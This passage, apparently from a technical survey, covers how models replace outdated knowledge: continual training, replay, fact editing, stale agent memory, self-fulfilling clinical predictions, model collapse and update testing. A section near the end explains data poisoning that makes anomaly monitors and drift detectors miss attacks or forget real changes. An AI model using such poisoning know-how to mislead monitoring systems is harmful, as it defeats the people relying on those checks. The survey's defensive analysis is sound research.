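| LoRA | 9.33 | 7.87 | 8.42 |
| Retrieval | 42.52 | 10.16 | 25.93 |

The continually trained models scored about as well on outdated answers as on updated ones. Retrieval, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, separated the two clearly, but its task was easy because the questions often repeated the passages' wording. It is also hard to conclude that training failed to remove old facts, because the model gave few of the outdated answers even before the updates.

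Kim and colleagues found one possible reason why changed facts are difficult to learn. Text about changed facts produced much smaller gradients than text about new facts, so training on it changed the parameters less. They suggest this happens because a revised sentence looks so much like the old one. Changed numbers and dates were the hardest to learn, and the answers about them almost never matched exactly.

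### Changed facts against a stable set

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested knowledge replacement and retention together. The study used Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026 to update Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, in three stages. Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The training questions excluded a set of 50 stable facts.

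They compared eight methods:

- **Prompt optimization.** GEPA and ACE leave the parameters alone and rewrite the instructions that accompany each question.
- **Supervised training.** SFT trains on the correct answers. SDFT uses self-distillation, which also pulls the model toward the outputs of its previous version.
- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers that the model generates itself.
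- **Context compression.** Cartridges condenses text into a small trainable add-on. In-place TTT adjusts some parameters temporarily for each input.

An answer counted as correct if its word-level F1, which combines precision and recall against the reference answer, was at least 0.5. GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on the stable set fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its optimizer received rewards only for changed facts, so errors on stable facts carried no penalty. SDFT learned the changed facts poorly, and its stable score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts, and it was the only parameter-training method whose stable score did not move in the opposite direction from its changed-fact score.

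These differences are small in absolute terms. With 50 questions, GEPA's loss on the stable set is three questions, and GRPO's average gain is less than one.

The study calls a model's failure to update when and how it should *catastrophic memorizing*. The name suggests a model that keeps an answer it should have replaced. The study also uses the term for damage to a model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but the two problems are better kept separate because a model can have either one without the other.

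Some of the changes were also doubtful. One test question about a changed fact gives Buenos Aires as São Paulo's twin city, but a city can have several twins, so the old answer may still be correct. The researchers therefore ran a cleaner version of the test that kept only relations with a single, checkable answer, removed cosmetic edits and gave partial credit.

In that version, the stable scores of SDFT and SDPO stayed roughly flat, so SDFT's earlier fall from 0.30 to 0.15 is not robust. SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model, and GRPO's stable score stayed flat.

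The ranking was different on another task, which was to predict from companies' annual filings whether each stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on one year of filings at a time, from 2015 to 2020. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while that of GEPA and GRPO fell. A single year of stock returns is noisy, and a method that adapts quickly can learn that noise as if it were a lasting pattern. Staying close to the previous model reduces that risk but is a disadvantage when a fact really has changed.

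The 62% is weak evidence too. If it comes only from the 50 test filings of the final year, coin flips would do at least as well about 6% of the time. All the methods in both comparisons used the same small model with reasoning turned off, and the researchers warn that the ranking may differ for larger models or models that reason.

### How much old text to replay

How much a model should rehearse old text also depends on the subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013 and then updated them with 113 further months of pages, up to July 2024. In month t, they spent a share α of the training budget on new text and divided the rest equally among earlier months, so that

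share of each earlier month = (1 − α) / (t − 1).

One version always used half new text (α = 1/2). Another gave every month an equal share (α = 1/t), so new text made up less than 1% by the end.

The table shows how much worse each model predicted text than a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and a negative number means that the updated model did better:

| Test text | No replay | Half old text | Equal share for every month |
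|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

(The last four rows compare each model with text from about the same date.)

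Replay improved results on mathematics and NumPy (a programming library from 1995) but worsened them on Stack Overflow (a site for programming questions) and PyTorch (a library from 2016). Replay can do harm without reintroducing obsolete facts. Web pages from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them uses up training that could have gone to relevant text. Replay even made the model worse at predicting the documentation of older PyTorch versions.

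On general web pages, training on half old text with a gradually falling learning rate roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation. But a single replay ratio, like a single sliding window, has the weakness of treating fast-changing and slow-changing subjects alike. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the ratio and filtering the old text.

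They also found that models without replay remained competitive on Wikipedia facts that had not changed. Later web pages repeat many such facts, so training on new text can partly substitute for replay. A fact that few people write about would get less of this protection.

### Editing one fact at a time

Fact editing changes a model's parameters to alter particular answers without further training on a large body of text. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, president, Donald Trump", and an edit replaces the object.

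Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, use that example to explain the three standard tests. Suppose an editor changes the president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden:

- **Reliability:** "Who is the President of the US?" should now get the answer Joe Biden.
- **Generality:** a differently worded version of the question should get the same answer.
- **Locality:** unrelated answers should not change. Asked whose catchphrase is "You're fired!", the model should still answer Donald Trump.

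An editor that changes nothing can still get a high locality score. On Llama 2 7B, the editor ROME scored 93% for locality on one dataset, but its reliability was 43.67%, compared with 43.70% before any edits. Engineers therefore have to read the two scores together, just as they need both rewrite and preservation accuracy for a classifier.

Ni and colleagues tried removing old facts before teaching new ones. They trained a copy of the model further on the old answers, which changed its parameters from θ to θ_old, and moved the original model in the opposite direction:

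θ′ = θ − λ(θ_old − θ),

where λ controls the strength of the removal. Then they trained the result on the new answers. On the same dataset, this raised reliability from 81.0% with ordinary training to 84.7%, and locality was almost unchanged at 70.9%. The subtraction is risky, however, because in some cases it destroyed the model's basic abilities.

### Facts that should change together

Locality tests usually cover unrelated facts, but some related facts should change with the edited one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that when the US gets a new president, the First Lady changes too, while the capital and the currency stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for these knock-on changes. The editing methods it tested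 often failed to make them, and a simple method that put the new fact in the prompt did best.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for 100 separate edits of popular subjects:

| Question after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Prince's sibling, when the question uses another name for Prince? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
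| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other facts that follow logically from the edit | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Facts about Prince that should stay the same | 60% | 50% | 22% |

(The questions illustrate each category, and the edits covered many other subjects.)

Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions about knock-on changes have answers that appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

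One remedy is to list the consequences of a changed fact first, then make all the edits together. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol but leaves Rose as her mother. The method applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, finds that Carol's spouse is Mary, and changes Alice's mother to Mary.

This makes the facts consistent, but Mary may not be Alice's mother. A father can remarry, and a correction to the father's name in a birth record gives no information about the mother. Which other facts should change depends on why the first one changed, as with Fred's raise in Boutilier's example.

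### Thousands of edits

A model in use for years would need many edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, study editors that alter a matrix of parameters in one calculation. For each fact, the editor records the vector h that enters the matrix and a target change v in the matrix's output. It then picks the change Δ to the matrix that minimizes

Σ ‖Δh − v‖² + λ‖Δ‖²,

where the sum runs over the facts in the batch. The first term is small when the edits take effect. The second keeps the change to the matrix small, with λ setting its weight.

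Older editors break down when engineers apply many batches in a row. After about 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, MEMIT scored zero on every test, including questions about unrelated facts. The newer editors keep a running mean and spread of the gradients from all edits so far and use them to rescale each new one. This removes the part that many edits share, so each edit concentrates on what is specific to its own fact. (Palit and colleagues likewise traced sudden forgetting to a shift that many facts shared.)

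With this rescaling, an editor called StableEdit scored 74.5% on edited facts after 500,000 edits to the same model. Its score on supposedly unrelated facts rose from 41.6% to 56.5%, so many of those answers also changed, mostly for the better. The average doesn't show how many correct answers became wrong.

The model also made limited use of its new facts. In a run with 20,000 edits, StableEdit scored 78.9% on direct questions and 37.2% on questions that required combining facts. Without rescaling, the edits had almost no effect, and the scores were 39.1% and 29.9%. Effective editing added about 40 points on direct questions but only about 7 on those that required combining facts.

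Long-term editing looks less effective in other tests. In *EtCon* (2025), whose evaluation is meant to resemble real use, the best competing editors averaged between 12.5% and 40.3% across reliability, generality and locality. EtCon's method averaged 44% to 57%, but its locality was only 24% to 34%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. The studies use different facts and scoring, so their percentages are not comparable, but an editor's success on one long test does not guarantee success on another.

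### Keeping facts in written notes

AI agents often keep notes from one session to the next. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have memory features that rewrite a user's notes in the background to keep them current. When a fact changes, such a system can overwrite the old note, keep it but mark it as superseded, or record the period when it was valid.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared ways of handling old notes on 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, a system might store a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. A search for his current team finds both notes because both contain his name. Across the 468 facts, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated note first 53% of the time.

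Qwen2.5 14B then answered each question from the five highest-ranked notes:

| What the memory system does | Notes kept | Current note ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every note and ranks by similarity | 995 | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keeps every note and moves the newer of the top two to the top | 995 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
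| Keeps every note and ranks the subject's notes by date | 995 | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Ranks the subject's notes by date and overwrites old ones | 464 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two systems always put the same note first and differ only in the notes below it. Yet when the notes had no dates, one system led to three times as many correct answers as the other. Finding the current note is therefore not enough if an undated old one appears with it. With the larger model GLM-4.6, the gap narrowed to 68.4% versus 97.9% correct answers.

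Showing the year of each note nearly eliminated the difference. Dating the notes worked about as well here as overwriting them, and it also preserves the history the retailer needs for disputes about old refunds.

Overwriting also requires the system to recognize that two notes concern the same fact. A system that matched full names exactly put the current note first 97.2% of the time when every note used the subject's full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Approximate matching of both notes and questions raised the lower figure to 83.1%.

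### How memory systems fail

Murshed also tested existing systems on 150 of the facts, and each failed in a different way. Graphiti correctly marked most superseded notes as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. Answers based on its notes were correct 59.3% of the time with the default search and 89.3% of the time when the search put valid notes first.

An older release of Mem0 sometimes updated a note's label without changing its text. Its top-ranked notes were current 91.3% of the time judging by their labels, but only 57.3% of the time judging by their text. A later release no longer had the step that decides whether a new note replaces an old one. With GLM-4.6, LangMem often combined old and new facts into one chronological note, and only 61.3% of the answers based on its notes were correct.

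ERASE, a published method that Murshed reimplemented, caused harmful forgetting in its stored notes. When a new note arrives, ERASE retrieves the five most similar stored notes and has a language model keep, rewrite or delete each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of the answers were correct. When the smaller Qwen2.5 14B made them, it deleted notes about people and organizations that did not appear in the new note, and the search could then find neither the old nor the new version of 13.3% of the facts.

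Dates can also fail to help if the system presents them badly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared a store of dated facts with prose notes on the facts' history. The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 with the dated store and 79 with the notes, because the dated store also returned old values.

Memory systems show similar weaknesses on older benchmarks. The same paper cites scores of 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep, which uses Graphiti, on MemoryAgentBench questions about replaced facts. It also cites a 2026 study by Patel that used the knowledge-update questions in LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations. In that study, the score of one system that maintained its own notes fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24 times longer.

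A fixed rule for removing old values can work well when the replacements are explicit. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), such a rule nearly eliminated answers that used superseded values. On a test about changing software code, it also shrank the memory from 60 facts to 31.

People often mention a change without saying which old facts it affects. For example, an assistant's notes might record that a customer collects parcels from a shop in Leeds, and the customer then mentions having moved to Bristol. The collection point is probably obsolete, although nobody has said so. *STALE* (2026) tests models on such implicit conflicts with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models that recognized an outdated memory did not always apply the new information, and they often accepted an old fact when a question was worded as if it were still true. Changes that made other memories obsolete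 in turn were especially difficult, as they are in fact editing.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record has withdrawn what the memory states, even though the memory's link to the original record is still correct. In the paper's test setup, a memory reads exactly the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source. The agent can tell whether the memory is stale only by looking up the record, and it has a limited number of lookups.

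## When the evidence of change is misleading

Looking up the current record helps only if the record is accurate. New data can contradict an old answer because people acted on a model's predictions, because a model generated the data, or because an attacker supplied them. Unlike random labeling errors, these contradictions do not cancel out as more data arrive, and a system that updates on them will replace knowledge that is still correct.

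### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Some hospital models predict which patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, are about to get much worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors can respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, blood pressure never falls.

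Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain warning sign would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, compared with 5% of patients without the sign. The model warns doctors about everyone with the sign, and treatment prevents nine cases in ten:

| Patients | Cases without early treatment | Cases in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with the sign | 400 | 40 |
| 1,000 without the sign | 50 | 50 |

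A model retrained on these records learns that patients with the sign are slightly safer than the others. If the hospital deploys it and doctors rely on its warnings, they no longer give patients with the sign early treatment. About 400 cases then occur among the next 1,000 of these patients, instead of 40.

P(Y | X) has fallen from 40% to 4%, so the records do show real drift. But, as in the example of domestic and foreign returns, the change comes from a condition that is not among the model's inputs, in this case early treatment. The sign is as dangerous as ever in an untreated patient, and doctors need to know that when they decide whom to treat.

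Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. A risk score reflects the danger, doctors take patients off the drug, and the updated score then underestimates how dangerous the drug is.

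The size of the effect depends on how well treatment works and how often doctors follow the model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated different levels of both, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They fixed sensitivity at 90%, so a model had to flag nine in ten of the patients who had the outcome. Then they measured specificity, the share of other patients whom the model correctly left unflagged:

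| What the hospitals did in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | It lost 9% to 39% specificity. |
| Used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built one that predicts death | The second model lost 8% to 15% specificity. |
| Used both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. In the second scenario, a different model caused the damage, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. The wide ranges reflect the simulated conditions, and a real hospital rarely knows in advance how well its treatments will work or how often its doctors will follow the advice.

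### Retraining again and again

Further retraining does not necessarily correct the mistake. Liley and colleagues prove that successive scores can settle at a value where the model predicts its own effect or keep alternating between two values.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give an example of a score that settles. A patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. One rule that fits their example is to treat a share of such patients equal to the score divided by 60%. Then

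new score = 50% − 40% × (old score / 60%) = 50% − ⅔ × old score.

The score starts at 50%, the correct untreated risk, then moves to 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and eventually settles at 30%. At that point doctors treat half of these patients, and 30% of the whole group have the bad outcome, so the score is perfectly accurate. Yet if the score had stayed at 50%, doctors would have treated 83% of the patients, and only 17% of the group would have had the bad outcome.

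Now suppose doctors respond more strongly, treating everyone with a score of 40% or more and proportionally fewer people below that. At a score of 40%, they treat everyone, so the next score is 10%. At a score of 10%, they treat a quarter of the patients, so the next score is 40%, and the cycle repeats.

Acting on predictions can also hide a real change. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients do not receive it and die, so the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them, the hospital will never have data showing it.

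An error-rate monitor would mislead in both hospitals. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a model that gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be helping them.

A model's decisions sometimes determine which outcomes anyone sees. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can give the model misleading evidence and undermine the usual guarantees that retraining will converge.

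### Estimating the risk without the model

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. In the sepsis example, a record of who received early treatment would explain the fall from 40% to 4%. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reports that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure for such records. It can also be impossible to specify how much a score influenced a decision, such as whether to operate.

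Even complete records cannot show the risk without treatment if doctors treated every patient with the sign. If they left a few untreated, they probably had reasons to think those patients were at lower risk.

Causal models are meant to adjust for such reasons. They estimate how a patient would fare under each possible treatment, for example by reweighting the records so that treated and untreated patients are comparable. The estimate can be wrong if doctors relied on something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked. Balcarcel and colleagues say the ideal data come from randomized trials. But trials are expensive and can take years, during which patients and medical practice may change.

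A *holdout set* provides a more direct comparison. The hospital randomly chooses some patients, withholds their scores from doctors, and retrains the model only on them. Doctors can still treat these patients using their own judgment, so the model learns the risk under ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for a holdout set.

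They applied this method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more people without a score. Using synthetic data that resembled the original study's, they estimated the best size at 10,271 people with one algorithm and 13,313 with another. Under their assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients require a holdout set only twice as large.

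Using a holdout set can harm the people in it. If doctors in the sepsis example would miss the sign without a warning, withholding warnings from 50 patients who have the sign would lead to about 20 cases of low blood pressure instead of 2.

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing these people. Random selection gives the most representative data, but the patients have not consented. Volunteers consent, but they may differ from other patients, which would make the next model less accurate. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but patients' care then depends on where they live, a "postcode lottery".

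Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that omitting a holdout set is often unethical, because inaccurate scores then harm the whole population. Their argument is persuasive when going without a score carries a small risk, but much weaker when the score warns of imminent shock. Chislett and colleagues accept that some holdout sets may be unjustifiable even with volunteers.

The problem already affects models in use. Family doctors in Scotland could see version 3 of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, while researchers were preparing version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that the doctors may have acted on the version 3 scores, and that this could affect the data used for version 4.

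### Training on a model's own outputs

A model can also produce misleading evidence without influencing anyone. Suppose the retailer does not want to store customers' messages, so its engineers train a model to generate realistic ones, then train each new generator on the previous one's output. If one generator produces no recall requests, the next has none to learn from. The generated data then make it look as if customers have stopped sending them. Researchers call this kind of degradation *model collapse*.

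Chance alone can make a rare subject disappear. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a particular heater, and each generator trains on 1,000 requests from the previous one and reproduces their proportions perfectly. The first set has a 37% chance of containing no request about the heater, and once that happens, no later generator can produce one. After five rounds, the chance that the subject has disappeared is about 73%.

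*ForTIFAI* (2025) shows the same effect with numbers that follow a bell curve. At each step, it estimates the curve's mean and variance from a sample, then draws the next sample from the estimated curve. The standard estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average, so after g rounds with N numbers in each,

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/N)^g.

With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance halves in about 69 rounds, and extreme values become rare. In the experiment, adding noise to the estimates made the collapse much faster.

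Common settings can speed up the loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a low temperature, which makes a generator favor its most likely outputs, removes rare events from the next training set. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the generator chose among the retailer's three types of request in a single step, the share of recalls would fall from 5% to 0.5% after one round and to 0.004% after two.

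Sanati and colleagues measure forgetting by training copies of a model on its own predictions, and they relate this measure to model collapse. Engineers who train a generator on its own output do much the same thing to the deployed model.

The severity of the collapse depends on what else is in the training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace all earlier data in every round. It also cites an argument that speakers of less common languages may experience collapse earlier and more severely, because text in those languages is already rare. Firms can keep their real data, however, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping past real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse.

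A simple calculation shows why real data help. Let λ be the synthetic share of the training data, and suppose that each generator produces recalls at only a tenth of the rate in its own training data. If recalls make up 5% of real requests, then

new share = (1 − λ) × 5% + λ × (old share / 10).

Recalls disappear when all the data is synthetic (λ = 1), but their share settles at about 2.6% when half the data is real. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a more general version of this result: retraining converges toward the part of the data that the model does not influence, provided that engineers limit the model's influence.

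Recalls still appear in this example, but at only about half their true share, so preventing total collapse is not enough to protect rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* addresses this by forecasting the chance that a generator's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level within a given number of rounds.

Under drift, keeping old real data has the same drawback as replay, because the model keeps learning the store-team rule along with the recall rule. Fresh real data would avoid this, provided the engineers can tell customers' messages from model-generated ones.

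### Data from an adversary

Some people benefit when a system stops recognizing something. A network monitor, for example, may learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a monitor for the internet's backbone networks and found that an adversary who could influence its training data could make it miss a later attack. They tested several forms of this manipulation, called *poisoning*, and developed a defense.

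Systems that adapt to slow change are especially easy to mislead. A test that compares today's data with yesterday's may miss a large change that happens in many small steps. The length of the system's memory also matters. If a monitor defines "normal" as the average of everything it has seen, each new example has less effect than the last. If it averages only the newest n examples, it can follow real change, but each new example always has a weight of 1/n, and the older ones that contradict it eventually drop out.

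Researchers have tried to calculate how much manipulation a monitor can withstand. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on what an adversary can achieve against a monitor based on averages, including when the adversary controls only part of the traffic. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how few examples an adversary would need to plant against three other methods. These results help an operator decide whether a monitor is safe enough to use.

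In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of poisoning in labeled data streams. *Instance-based* poisoning adds isolated false examples. They do not expect it to trigger a drift alarm, but it can distort how a system adapts to a real change. *Concept-based* poisoning adds false examples that together resemble a new rule, which can cause a false alarm or prevent the system from learning a real change. If a system resets its model after every alarm, one false alarm can make it forget many correct answers unrelated to the false examples.

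One paper argues that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish poisoning from real drift because they measure only how much the data have changed. It proposes a detector based on a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples, with training designed to limit the influence of corrupted ones. The detector tracks whether reconstruction errors are rising across batches. The paper reports that this detector is robust to poisoning on both fully and sparsely labeled streams.

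One approach to telling real drift from poisoning assumes that examples of real drift become more common over time, while poisoned examples usually remain a small minority. But a patient adversary may gradually add poisoned examples until they are no longer a small minority, and a real new rule may begin with only a few examples.

Change caused by an adversary can be real. When fraudsters switch to new tricks to avoid a model, their transactions are fraudulent, and the model needs to learn from them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classes such reactions as adversarial feedback loops. Data poisoning is different because the planted data misrepresent the cases the system will later have to judge.

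### Defenses that slow adaptation

One defense is to test every update on trusted reference data, such as a stable set of recall requests that the safety team has checked. The test can reveal damage to the recall rule, whatever caused it. But if the reference data include returns with their old labels, the test will also reject a correct update to the returns rule. Someone has to revise those labels before the update can pass, and the system gives outdated answers until then.

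Another defense limits how much each update can change. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 returns a day that the new policy sends to the warehouse, and its system can reroute at most another 2% of them each day. An adversary would need 50 days to redirect them all, but the limit would stop the attack only if someone investigated in time. The correct update would also take 50 days, and the system would misroute about 25,000 returns in the meantime.

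The retailer could also check where its data come from and accept a new rule only when several independent sources support it. This makes it harder for one person to plant a false rule, but real changes often start in one place. If a single store tries out the new returns policy, the system may reject that store's correct labels until other stores adopt the policy too.

### What the data can settle

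In some cases, the data do reveal a model's effect on its own predictions. The first three scores in the treatment example were 50%, 16.7% and 38.9%. The score fell by 33.3 points and then rose by 22.2. Hardt proves that the ratio of successive changes gives the strength of the feedback, here −22.2 / 33.3 = −⅔. The untreated risk is then

16.7% + ⅔ × 50% = 50%.

This recovers the correct value without a holdout set, but only if nothing else has changed. The same three scores would appear if treatment had no effect and the untreated risk had moved from 50% to 16.7% to 38.9%. Hardt shows that when the environment also changes, the ratio isolates the feedback only under further assumptions. Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an old model's errors come from drift or from treatment. A holdout set can help, because a real fall in risk would also appear among patients whose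 doctors never saw a score.

Fresh data from outside the loop can usually show what a generator has lost. If 5% of real customer requests are about recalls, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15. If the generator produces almost none, the cause is its training. A sample with no recalls is harder to interpret, since there may be no product under recall that month.

More data may not help against an adversary who can imitate a real change perfectly. As with unlabeled messages and a new returns policy, no test can distinguish between two explanations that make the data equally likely. But a real policy change also has effects outside the data stream, such as returned kettles arriving at the warehouse, and the retailer can call the warehouse to check for them.

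## Tests, records and authority for deliberate replacement

The retailer's engineers can call the warehouse to confirm that the returns policy changed, but the call can't confirm that the new model changed only what the policy required. One training run replaced the returns rule, as the engineers intended, but also accidentally damaged the recall rule. To tell the intended change from the accidental one afterward, they need a record, made before the run, of what someone wanted to change.

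### What makes a replacement intentional

Four conditions are a reasonable starting point:

- Authority: someone entitled to decide the matter stated what should change.
- Scope: that person named the affected inputs before the update.
- Testing: the engineers checked that knowledge outside the scope survived.
- Restoration: the engineers can bring back the old version.

Suppose one system retrains itself every night on the last 30 days of requests, and another changes only when a manager enters a new policy by hand:

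| Condition | Nightly retraining | Policy change by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | No. An engineer approved the schedule, but nobody chose a rule to change. | Yes, if the manager is responsible for returns. |
| Scope | No. Any answer can change on any night. | Yes, if the entry specifies which requests it covers. |
| Testing | Only if the engineers built a test into the schedule. | Only if someone runs one. |
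| Restoration | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions. | Yes, if the manager saved the old rule. |

The nightly system will probably replace the store-team rule correctly within a few weeks. But it would make the same replacement if a faulty form had mislabeled the returns, and it may damage the recall rule after 30 days without recalls.

The nightly update could stay automated and still come close to meeting all four conditions. The head of returns could give it standing permission to change routes for returns only, provided it passes a test on everything else and keeps the last 30 versions. It would still fall a little short on authority, because permission to change a rule is weaker than a decision to change it, and the head of returns might not learn for weeks that the store-team rule was gone.

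A change entered by hand can still be wrong. For example, a manager might write a rule that sends all messages about returning a product to the warehouse team, which would wrongly include messages about recalled heaters. The manager would have had the authority to make the change and stated its scope, but the scope would be too wide. Testing the rule on old recall messages would reveal the mistake before any customer noticed it.

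Of the four conditions, authority and scope make a replacement intentional. If a heater catches fire and the safety director reroutes every message about heaters within the hour, the change is intentional even with no test and no backup. Testing shows whether the system did what the director wanted and nothing else, and restoration limits the damage if it did not. An ordinary release can wait until all four conditions are met. Even then, the new rule may be wrong, because the person with authority may have misunderstood the policy.

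### Changed sets and stable sets

To test a release, engineers need both a stable set and a *changed set*, which contains requests within the scope and their new correct answers. As with rewrite and preservation accuracy, neither score means much alone. For example, a model that sends every message to the warehouse team can get a perfect score on the changed set.

The most useful test items are near the edge of the scope. For the returns policy, these include oddly worded returns, which belong in the changed set, and recall messages that read like returns, which belong in the stable set. Engineers should also score each group of requests separately, because a loss on recalls may not show in an average.

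A group's score can still hide losses on individual items. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a *negative flip* as an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The negative flip rate is

number of negative flips / number of test items.

Suppose engineers test two models on the same 1,000 requests:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
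|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new model raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, but it fails on 50 of the 900 requests that the old model got right, so the people who sent those 50 get worse results. The negative flip rate is 5%, because 50 of the 1,000 total requests went from right to wrong.

Negative flips can occur even when the data does not change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were images that only the first copy classified correctly, replacing it with the second would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%. A system that retrains from scratch every night can therefore make errors on inputs it previously handled correctly, even if its data is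 unchanged.

Even a much more accurate model can introduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early and far less accurate image classifier, 3% of the images were negative flips. The new model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence, according to *ELODI* (2022), so sending only low-confidence cases to a person would not catch them all.

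An update can also make a correct answer more fragile. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes items that the new model still classifies correctly but no longer robustly. The retailer could look for similar damage by adding reworded copies of old messages to the stable set.

Under real drift, engineers have to count flips against the current labels, or every correctly rerouted return would count as a negative flip. In the retailer's retraining, the number of recalls routed correctly fell from 475 to 200 out of 500, so at least 275 were negative flips.

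### Training for fewer negative flips

Copying the old model would reduce the negative flip rate to zero, but would also preserve every mistake. Ordinary distillation has a milder form of this problem. Yan and colleagues' *focal distillation* multiplies the pull on each training example by

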